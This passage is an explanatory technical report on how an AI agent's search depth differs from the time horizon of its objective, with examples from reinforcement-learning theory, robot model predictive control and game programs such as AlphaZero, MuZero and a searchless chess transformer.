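# Planning horizon and objective horizon in AI agents

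## The two horizons and how a value function joins them

An AI agent is a system, such as a robot arm, a chess program or a video recommender, that chooses a series of actions in an environment. Its planning horizon, or search depth, usually written H, is the number of future steps it explicitly works out before choosing an action. Its objective horizon is how far into the future outcomes count toward the quantity that its training or planning maximizes.

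Many systems that look only three moves ahead can still pursue outcomes beyond those moves, so an agent's planning horizon can be shorter than its objective horizon. A planner can stop its search after a few steps and add an estimate of the value of everything that would follow. If the estimate covers the distant future, the planner takes that future into account when it chooses. This matters in AI safety, where people propose to make agents safe by keeping them short-sighted, and warn of agents that plan far ahead. Such claims can be true of only one of the two horizons.

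### Rewards, returns and values

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step the environment is in some state s (the position on the board, the angles of the robot's joints). The agent chooses an action a, receives a reward r that scores this one step, and finds itself in a new state, which may depend partly on chance. Counting the present step as step 0, the return is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards weighted less:

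G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its weight; with γ = 0.95, it keeps 36%. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward r₀ counts, and training each action only on its own immediate reward is called myopic optimization.

For any γ above 0, the weights shrink without reaching zero, so a discounted objective has no definite cutoff. Researchers often measure its length by the sum of the weights, 1/(1−γ), which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95. This measure is rough, because more than a third of the total weight lies beyond those 20 steps.

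Some tasks do have an edge, such as a game of chess. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up the rewards. If it ends at step T, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^T r_T

and nothing that happens after T enters the sum.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A value function estimates the return that will follow from a given state. The exact value function of a policy π is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π from there:

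V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and acting by π

The optimal value function V∗ gives the highest expected return that any policy can reach from each state. Since the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next state on, V∗ satisfies the Bellman equation:

V∗(s₀) = max over a₀ of E[ r₀ + γV∗(s₁) ]

Agents mostly have to learn their value estimates from experience. The direct way is to wait for the whole return and then move the estimate toward it. Bootstrapping instead trains the estimate on a target that contains another estimate in place of the later rewards:

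target for V̂(s₀) = r₀ + γV̂(s₁)

(The hat marks an estimate.) Each such update uses a single observed reward. When the agent receives a reward, the update raises the estimate for the state just before it. On a later pass, that higher estimate raises the estimate for the state before that, and so on backward. An agent that trains on one-step fragments of experience can therefore learn a value function that accounts for rewards hundreds of steps ahead.

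### A short search with a long sum

A truncated planner stops its search after H steps. It needs a model, meaning something that predicts the next state and reward for any action it considers. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, write down two versions of what such a planner maximizes. The plain version adds up H discounted rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1)

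The other version adds a terminal value, which is the value estimate at the last state searched and stands for everything beyond it:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

In both versions, the planner scores many candidate plans, carries out only the first action of the best one, and then replans by making a new H-step plan from the state it has reached. The H-step window moves with the agent, unlike a fixed deadline, which gets closer.

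Sikchi and colleagues point out that planning without a terminal value function is a special case of planning with one, where the terminal value is zero in every state. Such a planner chooses as if nothing good or bad could happen after step H. In this case the planning horizon does cap the objective horizon, as people commonly assume.

Now put the exact V∗ in the terminal slot. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, give the derivation for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, and the discounted version only adds powers of γ. Start from the Bellman equation at s₀. The same equation holds one step later, so V∗(s₁) is the maximum over a₁ of E[ r₁ + γV∗(s₂) ]. Substituting this for V∗(s₁) gives

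V∗(s₀) = max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V∗(s₂) ]

where the maximum now runs over a₀ and over the choice of a₁ in whatever state s₁ turns out to be. After H − 1 such substitutions the equation reads

V∗(s₀) = max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V∗(s_H) ]

The H-step planner maximizes the right-hand side, and the left-hand side does not contain H. So for every H ≥ 1, the best plan scores the highest return obtainable over the whole infinite future, and its first action is optimal for that future.

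When outcomes are partly random, the later choices in a plan have to depend on the states that come up. A planner that picks one fixed sequence of actions each time it plans is guaranteed to match the equation only if H = 1 or the environment is deterministic.

Searching more than one step is useful because nobody has V∗ for most interesting problems, so the agent must rely on an estimate. Each extra step of search replaces a bit of the estimate with the model's predictions and multiplies the weight of the estimate's error by γ. Deeper search also takes more computation. An exhaustive search over four actions and ten steps has to examine about a million sequences. Depth can also speed up learning. Efroni and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs fewer samples the deeper it searches, with their bound falling roughly in proportion to one over the depth. The task's own horizon stays the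 same at every search depth.

### Take or wait

Suppose an agent makes only one decision, between "take" and "wait". "Take" gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the episode. "Wait" gives no reward for steps 0 to 19, then a reward of 10 at step 20.

With γ = 0.95, waiting is worth 10 × 0.95²⁰ = 3.58 and taking is worth 1, so an agent with this objective should wait. A one-step planner with the exact terminal value does wait. After one step of waiting, the payoff is 19 steps away, so V∗(s₁) = 3.77 and the planner values waiting at 0 + 0.95 × 3.77 = 3.58. It computes this without simulating the step at which the payoff arrives. A ten-step planner without a terminal value counts only ten rewards of zero for waiting, so it takes the reward of 1.

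With γ = 0.5 the payoff shrinks to 10 × 0.5²⁰, about 0.00001. Even a search that runs all the way to the payoff ends in taking. (Such a search needs H = 21, since the H rewards in the sum carry weights from γ⁰ to γ^(H−1).)

| Discount factor γ | Steps searched, H | Terminal value | Score of "wait" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | exact | 3.58 | wait |
| 0.95 | 10 | exact | 3.58 | wait |
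| 0.95 | 10 | none | 0 | take |
| 0.95 | 21 | none | 3.58 | wait |
| 0.5 | 1 | exact | 0.00001 | take |
| 0.5 | 21 | none | 0.00001 | take |

Planning depth changes the action only when γ is high and the terminal value is missing. Otherwise the discount factor determines the action, which switches at γ ≈ 0.891, where 10γ²⁰ = 1.

### What the terminal value has to be

Whether a truncated planner optimizes over an infinite horizon depends on its terminal value, and in particular on how that value was learned.

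The value function has to be at least accurate enough to rank the options correctly. This is easy in the example. The one-step planner waits if its estimate for the state after waiting exceeds 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the true value is 3.77. An estimate of half the true value still gives the right action, but one that leaves out the payoff makes the planner take instead of wait. Sikchi and colleagues bound the loss that such errors can cause in the general case.

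The value function must also be learned under a long-horizon objective. If the one-step planner with γ = 0.95 uses a value function learned with γ = 0.5, the state after waiting is worth only 0.00002, so the planner takes instead of waiting. With the two discounts swapped, a one-step planner scores waiting at 0.5 × 3.77 = 1.89 and waits. If that same planner searches ten steps, the score falls to 0.5¹⁰ × 5.99, about 0.006, and it takes. Deeper search makes it more short-sighted because each step searched applies the planner's own steep discount. Few designers would build this combination on purpose, but it shows that we can tell little about what an agent is acting for from its search depth alone.

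Finally, a learned value function can cover the infinite future and still mislead a planner, because it describes the policy it was learned from, which may not be the policy the planner follows. Suppose the waiting agent in the example must choose between two doors at step 5, and only the left one leads to the payoff. If the value function comes from an old policy that always chose the right-hand door, its estimate that waiting is worth nothing is correct for that policy. A one-step planner that relies on this estimate will take rather than wait. A six-step planner will wait, because its search includes the choice of door, and even the old policy collects the 10 once it is past the left door.

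The same gap occurs in practice. The system that Sikchi and colleagues built learns the value of a policy supplied by a neural network called the actor, but a planner chooses the robot's actions. They call this mismatch "actor divergence". It can let errors build up through bootstrapping and destabilize learning, so they keep the planner's actions close to the actor's.

### Two meanings of "planning horizon"

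The literature does not make any of this easy to keep straight, because it uses "planning horizon" for both lengths.

In *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth define the planning horizon as how far the agent "looks into the future" when deciding what to do, counted in stages, or time points. A finite horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, and a greedy or myopic planner looks only one. This definition describes search depth, but their opening example is at least as much about which outcomes count. A dog comes when called for the sake of a reward, but plausibly does not act for goals months away, as people do when they work now for next year's holiday. The word "myopic" is similarly ambiguous, since it means H = 1 in the textbook but usually means γ = 0 in reinforcement learning. The one-step planner that waits 20 steps for its payoff is myopic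 only in the textbook's sense.

Reinforcement-learning papers often use "planning horizon" to mean the discount factor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish an "evaluation horizon" from a "planning horizon". The first is the problem's discount factor, which is used to score a policy, and the second is the discount factor that the planning algorithm uses. They treat "discount factor" and "planning horizon" as interchangeable, and note that tree-search programs usually convert the discount factor γ into a search depth of 1/(1−γ). Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, define the planning horizon as 1/(1−γ). In this report's terms, both papers describe an objective horizon.

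Under the two usages, agents that both have "a planning horizon of ten" can make opposite choices. With γ = 0.9, the horizon in Lefebvre and Durand's sense is ten steps. Waiting is then worth 10 × 0.9²⁰ = 1.22, and an agent that fully optimizes this objective will wait. An agent that searches ten steps and has no terminal value will take.

These papers report that a shorter planning horizon can produce better policies, even when those policies are judged over the long horizon. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, explains that if the agent's model is accurate, the only benefit of shortening the horizon is to save computation, at the risk of worse plans. But most agents have to estimate their model from limited data. With γ near 0, the best policy depends on immediate rewards and hardly at all on predictions of what comes next.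 With γ near 1, it depends on long chains of predicted transitions, and the planner tends to overfit by picking whichever policy looks best because of errors in those predictions.

Jiang and colleagues make the idea precise by counting the policies that could be optimal under some set of transitions, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties. The number never falls as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states (again barring a special case). With ten states and two actions, that means at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with a low γ therefore has fewer policies it could wrongly choose. Their bound on the loss has one part that shrinks as γ approaches the evaluation discount factor and another that grows with γ but shrinks as data accumulate,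 so an intermediate γ is generally best.

Their experiments fit this. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, scored every policy at γ = 0.99, and estimated the models from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The best γ for planning averaged well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. They also varied actual search depth, using a tree-search program on a benchmark task called RockSample. An intermediate depth did best there too, and the best depth increased as the program sampled more trajectories per decision. The paper therefore has evidence about both horizons, although it uses the same name for them.

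Lefebvre and Durand extend the argument to agents that only partially observe the state. They split the loss into a bias, which comes from optimizing a shorter objective than the true one, and a variance, which comes from the faulty model. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising γ no longer changes the optimal policy. In the take-or-wait example, this threshold is the 0.891 found above. Past the threshold, the bias is zero and a longer objective can only add variance.

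As they merged the states of 10,000 random ten-state problems into fewer distinguishable observations, the threshold tended to fall. With a single observation, γ = 0 was already optimal, because if every situation looks the same, the agent cannot tell that any action leads to a better one.

They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With clean sensors, agents trained with the largest discount factor, 0.98, earned the most reward. With moderate sensor noise, agents with smaller discount factors could do better, and with heavy noise, agents didn't learn the task with any discount factor. All were trained with PPO, a common algorithm that produces a network mapping sensor readings directly to actions. These agents do not search ahead, so in this experiment the "shallow planning" of the paper's title can only refer to the objective.

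## Robot controllers that plan a few steps and estimate the rest

Many robots run on model predictive control (MPC), a method in which the controller keeps making short plans and discarding most of each one. It needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, and a cost for every step, such as the distance to a target plus the effort of the motors. (Control engineers minimize costs where reinforcement learning maximizes rewards, which only flips the sign.) The controller then runs the replanning loop from the previous section, which on a robot has four steps:

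1. From the current state, simulate H steps under many candidate action sequences.
2. Search for the sequence with the lowest total cost, for instance by sampling sequences at random and then sampling again near the cheap ones.
3. Execute the first action of the best sequence.
4. Measure the state that the robot has actually reached, and go back to 1.

Replanning makes up for errors in the model. In *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018), Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues had a simulated robot hand push one box to a target spot while leaving two others in place. A planner that computed the whole route in advance and followed it without adjusting it succeeded in 98% of tasks when its physics model was exact, but in only 24.5% when the researchers randomly varied the boxes' shape, friction and density with a standard deviation of 10%. The success rate of their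 best replanning controller, which looked six actions ahead, fell only from 94.4% to 94.0%.

A controller that replans has to finish each plan before the next action is due, which favors short plans. The robot arm in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (Jordana, Kleff and colleagues, 2025) computes a new plan 100 times a second. Each plan has ten steps of 50 milliseconds, so the arm simulates half a second of its future. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) gives a second reason for keeping plans short, that predictions become less certain the further ahead they go.

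### What a terminal cost adds

A short plan leaves out most of the return under a long-horizon objective. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99. The full return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The first ten steps contribute (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 9.6, so a ten-step plan without a terminal value leaves out about 90% of the return. Such a plan would need 230 steps to cover 90% of the return.

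Ignoring what happens after the last planned step is harmless if every candidate plan leads to an equally good future. Otherwise, the controller may choose a plan that scores well for ten steps but leaves the arm pressed against an obstacle that it has to get around.

Control engineers therefore add a terminal cost, their version of the terminal value. Hatch and Boots (2021) write in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* that too short a prediction horizon makes MPC myopic. This applies to a controller without a good terminal cost, because its planning horizon cuts off its objective. They also write that an accurate value function used as terminal cost "effectively allows MPC to reason over an infinite horizon". The controller still simulates only H steps, but its objective horizon is infinite. If the estimate is exact, the choice is optimal at any depth, as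 the previous section showed. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) concludes that engineers should put their effort into the terminal cost instead of the horizon length.

Accurately estimating the cost beyond the planned steps is the hard part. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an arbitrary terminal weight is not necessarily a correct long-term model. Hatch and Boots take their estimate from a route planner. Before the robot moves, the planner grows a tree of paths backward from the goal and records the cost of getting from each node to the goal. The controller simulates a short movement, looks for nodes near its end point, and adds the lowest total cost of reaching one of those nodes and continuing to the goal.

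Hatch and Boots compared this with a controller that kept only the single best path from the tree, so the two differed only in how much of the map their terminal cost covered. They generated 200 trees on four simulated maps and ran each controller five times per tree. With fixed obstacles, both nearly always reached the goal. Then they added moving obstacles that had been left out of the route planning. Failures rose sharply for the controller with the single path but only slightly for the one with the full tree, which had estimates for the places where a robot ends up after dodging something.

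### How much an imperfect planner can lose

Sikchi and colleagues derived a limit on how far an H-step planner with a learned model and a learned terminal value can fall short of the best possible policy. Writing J for expected return, π∗ for the best policy and π for the planner's, the bound is

J(π∗) − J(π) ≤ 2/(1−γ^H) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v ]

where

C = R_max × (sum of γ^t t ε_m for t = 0 to H−1) + γ^H H ε_m V_max

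The value error ε_v is the largest gap between V̂ and V∗ in any state. The model error ε_m is the largest distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search error ε_p is how far the chosen plan falls short of the best plan the search could have found. R_max is the largest possible reward, and V_max is the largest possible value estimate.

The value error is multiplied by γ^H because a plan uses the value estimate only at its end. Model error accumulates with each simulated step. After t steps, the predicted state probabilities can be off by t times ε_m, so C grows with depth. The factor 2/(1−γ^H) adds up the losses of successive plans.

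That last factor makes depth look better than it is for a typical robot. To keep the proof simple, Sikchi and colleagues assume that the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again, so deeper plans also mean fewer plans. For a controller that replans at every step, a result from Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is more useful. They prove that with an exact deterministic model and a perfect search, a single decision loses at most 2γ^H ε_v. Summed over all later decisions, this comes to 2γ^H ε_v/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the most that one unit of value error can cost is:

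| Depth H | If the agent executes the whole plan | If it replans at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 181 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 121 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 73 |

Planning deeper improves the guarantee in both columns, but an agent that replans constantly needs far more depth to get the same guarantee. Without discounting, later errors count in full. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), the corresponding bound for a one-step planner grows by 2ε with every step the agent takes, where ε is the value error.

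Sikchi and colleagues describe the drawback of planning further ahead as an added dependence on model error, compared with a one-step planner that uses the true dynamics and so has no model error. How quickly this dependence then grows with depth depends on V_max. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and V_max = 10, one unit of model error adds 1,980 to the bound on lost return at depth 1, about 2,800 at depth 10 and about 6,000 at depth 50. If V_max takes its highest sensible value, R_max/(1−γ) = 100, the growth of C and the shrinking factor in front of it cancel exactly, and one unit adds 19,800 at every depth. Since no policy's return can exceed 100 here, a model error of 1% would already make that guarantee empty. The bound is best read as a list of what can go wrong and where depth helps, not as a prediction of how a robot will perform.

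Model error is a familiar problem with long searches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts two well-known planning agents, PETS and TD-MPC2. PETS has no terminal value, so it must search further ahead to account for distant rewards, and its prediction errors compound over the long simulation. TD-MPC2 avoids this by combining a short search with a learned terminal value.

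### Same depth, different terminal cost

Jordana and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison on real hardware, using a KUKA iiwa, an industrial arm with seven joints. The arm had to move its tip back and forth between two targets with a thin rod in the way. They compared two controllers that searched ten steps ahead and began each search from the same initial guess. Only one controller had a terminal cost, which was a learned value function.

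Without the value function, the arm got stuck going under the rod. With it, the arm went over the rod and reached the target. This detour took more speed and torque, so the accumulated cost rose faster at first, but it ended up lower than without the value function.

The objective in this experiment has no discounting and no end, yet the arm was trained using even shorter searches. In each of 500 training rounds, the computer solved five-step planning problems from many starting positions, using the previous round's value function as the terminal cost, and then fitted a new value function to the results. This is bootstrapping with five-step fragments. Training took 3 hours and 20 minutes on ordinary processors.

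Jordana and colleagues also tilted the rod to angles not covered in training. The value function was of little use at these angles, so the arm no longer reliably found its way around the rod. It still avoided hitting the rod, because the search forbids collisions within its half second regardless of the value function's estimates. In this design, the arm relies on the long-horizon estimate to reach its target and on the short search to avoid collisions.

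The paper shows what the arm did but gives no success rate. *TACTIC* (2026) reports a small test of a robot that manipulates objects with its whole arm. In a maze, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with a learned terminal value and in 2 of 10 without one. Sikchi and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated walking and manipulation tasks, where a planner with the same search depth but no terminal value did poorly, as did one whose terminal value described the agent's past behavior instead of the best behavior available. They also simulated a radio-controlled car that earned reward for following a circle at a set speed. Only the planners with a terminal value learned to drift around the circle.

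### Same kind of estimate, different depth

How much depth matters is a rough measure of how poor the terminal cost is.

Search depth made little difference on one easy task. Jordana and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it in one go, so it has to swing back and forth several times to get upright. With a learned terminal cost, the total cost was 4.57 for a one-step search, 4.50 for ten steps and 4.41 for twenty, so searching twenty times as deep reduced it by only 3.5%. For the arm, they ran 1,000 simulations from random starting positions, without obstacles, and deeper searches again came closer to the best achievable cost. This was true even when they trained the value network directly on near-exact answers, which suggests that the network was too small to represent the value function precisely.

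Banerjee and colleagues found a larger effect. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal inside two thick, concentric circular walls, which rotate and have one gap each. A shield, a program that checks each action before the vehicle takes it, allows an action only if a simple backup maneuver such as braking could still bring the vehicle to safety afterward. In older designs, the backup maneuver takes over whenever an action fails the check, which tends to leave the vehicle stranded outside the wall. In the new design, a planner searches H steps ahead through states that pass the check and adds a learned estimate of the value beyond the last step.

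In the version of this task where the vehicle can accelerate in any direction, the new shield with a depth of five intervened 24 times per attempt, compared with 240 for the older design. The average return was 13.0 instead of −0.9. Banerjee and colleagues then repeated the task with depths of 1, 5 and 9. At depth 1, the average return was much lower and the shield intervened much more often. Depth 9 reached good performance sooner than depth 5, but the two ended up performing equally well. The computation the search required grew roughly exponentially with depth, so learning faster at depth 9 took much more computation.

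The failure at depth 1 has two possible causes, which this experiment does not separate. The value function may have been too inaccurate to rely on after a single step. The shallow search may also have produced worse training data, and therefore a worse value function, because the vehicle learned from the actions the planner chose.

The vehicle's safety here depends on the shield rather than on either horizon. The shield applies the same check at every depth, and if the planner finds nothing acceptable, the backup maneuver takes over. The guarantee against collisions also requires a perfect deterministic model of the surroundings, a requirement that Banerjee and colleagues list as a limitation.

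Bejjani and colleagues varied both the search and the value estimate in their box-pushing task, and their results show that a better estimate can make up for less search. They describe the horizon as a way to choose how much to rely on the value function and how much on the model. With no lookahead, the robot chose whichever action had the highest learned value and succeeded in 48% of tasks. Simulating three sequences of three actions raised this to 78%, and six sequences of six actions raised it to 88%, though part of the gain may come from the larger number of sequences. After further training improved the value function, the robot succeeded in 89% of tasks with three sequences of three actions. That was about as often as the larger search had succeeded with the old value function, and it took less than half the time per task.

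### When the goal moves further away

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (August 2026), Singh traced an apparent limit on planning depth to a bad terminal cost. The system was a reproduction of LeWorldModel, which compresses each image of a scene into a 192-number embedding and predicts how the embedding changes with each action. The task was TwoRoom, a simulated arena divided by a wall with a doorway. The planner always searched 25 steps ahead and scored each plan by the squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the goal image's embedding.

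The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away and 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. Poor long-range prediction doesn't seem to explain the drop. Singh found that even 75 steps ahead, the model's prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

The fault was in the score, which is the distance between embeddings. Singh calls it the planner's objective, but this report calls it a terminal cost because it represents everything still to be done when the simulation stops. The distance between embeddings rises with the real distance up to about 80 arena units, levels off, and then falls beyond about 120 units, so moving away from a distant goal can improve the score. Of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended further from the goal than they started.

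Singh replaced the score and changed nothing else. One replacement read the agent's position out of the embedding with a simple linear formula and measured the straight-line distance to the goal. The other was a small network that had learned, from pairs of recorded images, to estimate how many steps apart they were. Each figure below comes from 50 attempts:

| Model | Terminal cost | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 100 steps away |
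|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's reproduction | distance between embeddings | 94% | 26% |
| Singh's reproduction | straight-line distance | 92% | 88% |
| Singh's reproduction | learned number of steps | 98% | 98% |
| original release | distance between embeddings | not given | 14% |
| original release | straight-line distance | not given | 70% |
| original release | learned number of steps | not given | 34% |

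In the reproduction, success with the learned estimate did not depend on how far away the goal was, even though the search covered only a quarter of the longer distance. The learned estimate worked better than straight-line distance because it accounted for the wall. For points the same distance apart, the estimate was on average 24% higher when the wall stood between them.

The order reversed on the model that LeWorldModel's developers released. The learned estimate more than doubled the success rate, but straight-line distance succeeded twice as often as the learned estimate. This model predicts less accurately than the reproduction, with a one-step error of 0.410 against 0.116. The learned network had trained on real images, and its error was 74% higher on the states this model imagined. Training it on imagined states as well cut that gap to 11%, but the 34% in the table already includes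 this correction. Distorted inputs affected straight-line distance less. Sikchi and colleagues' bound has separate terms for value error and model error, but here model error increased value error.

Singh studied a single environment, with one training run per model, but other studies of the same kind of planner support the same explanation. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) also found that LeWorldModel's embedding distance tracks real distance only between nearby points, and that searching four times as many candidate plans did not make up for this. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a learned value function brought most planners close to a perfect score in TwoRoom, although they used very different search methods and amounts of computation. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) used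 a different maze with goals 200 steps away. Pointing the unchanged planner at a nearby waypoint on a precomputed route raised its success rate from 12% to 85%, while a stronger search aimed at the distant goal reached 9%.

A much deeper search might have rescued Singh's original planner. The embedding distance is zero at the goal, so a search that reached the goal would rank its plans correctly even with the bad score. Designers can therefore set a robot's search depth and its objective separately, though depth matters more when the estimate of what lies beyond the search is worse. The KUKA arm would seem short-sighted if judged only by its half-second simulation, but its terminal cost lets it act on an infinite sum of costs.

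## Game programs that search shallowly or not at all

A board game has a definite end, and only the result counts. A chess program's search usually stops long before checkmate, so whether the program plays for the final result depends on how it scores the positions where the search stops.

### How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For a given position, the network computes a probability for each move (its policy output) and an estimate of the game's result (its value output), where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

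Before each move, AlphaZero runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, which grow a tree of possible continuations:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves that are already in the tree.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and let the network evaluate it.
3. Use the value estimate to update the average for every move on the path.

It then normally plays the move that it tried most often. In step 1, it picks the move with the highest score under a rule that its successor MuZero also uses, in roughly this form:

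score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves in the position. After 100 simulations, an untried move gets a bonus of 6.25 if the network gave it a probability of 50%, but only 0.125 if the probability was 1%. The network's probabilities therefore largely determine which lines the search examines. AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, searched 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

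After AlphaZero plays a game against itself, training moves the network's value estimate for each position toward the final result. There is no discounting and no reward before the end, so the return from any position is the result of the game. The lines in the search tree have different lengths, but the network scores the last position of each by how the game is likely to end. Even if the search looked only one move ahead, AlphaZero would still choose moves based on the expected final result.

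MuZero does the same in board games, although it has to learn its own model of how moves change the position. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, also trained it on Atari video games, which can last half an hour and award points along the way. There they used bootstrapping, with ten observed rewards followed by an estimate:

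target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹r₉ + γ¹⁰ν₁₀

The last term, ν₁₀, is the value that the tree search computed ten steps later. MuZero picks an Atari action every fourth frame, so the ten rewards cover two-thirds of a second. With γ = 0.997, the objective extends much further, to 333 steps (about 22 seconds) as measured by 1/(1−γ). A point scored a minute from now has 7% of the weight of a point scored now. MuZero therefore uses the same search algorithm for an objective that covers the whole game in Go and mostly the next minute in Atari.

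### How much depth contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested which uses of search MuZero needs. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small 9×9 board. They compared versions that used tree search for only some purposes, on a scale from 0% for a random policy to 100% for the full program:

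| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| none (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| computing the targets for learning | 68.5% |
| both of these | 90.3% |
| both, plus choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Searching in the final test added little, except in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum.

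Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree during training to one, two, three or five steps. This made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Go and Sokoban, but even there two steps were enough for reasonable performance. Deep trees hurt performance in a simplified Pac-Man game. These scores measure how well the policy network played on its own after training, so they show how little search depth it needed during training, not how deeply a finished program should search.

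A trained Go program still plays better with more search. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and its play kept improving when they allowed up to ten seconds. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations. The useful depth also varies within a game. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) notes that looking ahead does little to show which opening move is better but helps immensely in a complicated middle game.

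One proposal is to search deeply only where the value estimate is furthest from the truth. For example, in a chain of n states with a reward only at the end, one-step lookahead takes n rounds of learning before the value estimate at the start reflects the reward. Searching h steps from every state takes n/h rounds, and so does searching more than one step from only h − 1 well-chosen states per round. All three methods end up with the same policy.

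### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess program that does not search when it plays. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for up to 50 milliseconds per estimate and produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version has 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the program predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest chance.

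This program reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so the two ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. The program solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves. Memorization cannot explain its performance, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

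Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design, with and without search:

| Program | Policy output only | Value output only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The transformer's Elo rating in this tournament was 2299. Search raised each program's rating more than 400 points above that of its better searchless version, so the version with search would be expected to take over 90% of the points in a match between the two. Search made the programs better at winning, but all versions were playing to win, with or without it.

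Ruoss and colleagues had labeled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so their transformer rated a mate in three moves no better than a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans and could end up drawing or even losing. This would be harmless with an exact value function, because any move that gave up the win would score lower. But a learned estimate is sometimes wrong, and a longer game creates more chances for error. When the five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, so the program's games still involved some search.

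### Look-ahead inside the network

A program that doesn't search a tree may still plan inside its network, where an observer cannot see it. Good moves alone do not show whether it does. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of "long-term planning" in which a network built by Leela's developers finds a famous king march from a game by Nigel Short. The network may have worked out the march, or it may have recognized a type of position in which marching the king is good.

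Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the inside of Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network keeps separate numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check which squares affected its choice. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. They counted each turn by either side as one move, so the "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

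They found three signs of look-ahead:

- They replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the third move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move by as much as a fall from 50% to 13%, on average. Squares with no part in the first move, the third move or the alteration mattered much less.
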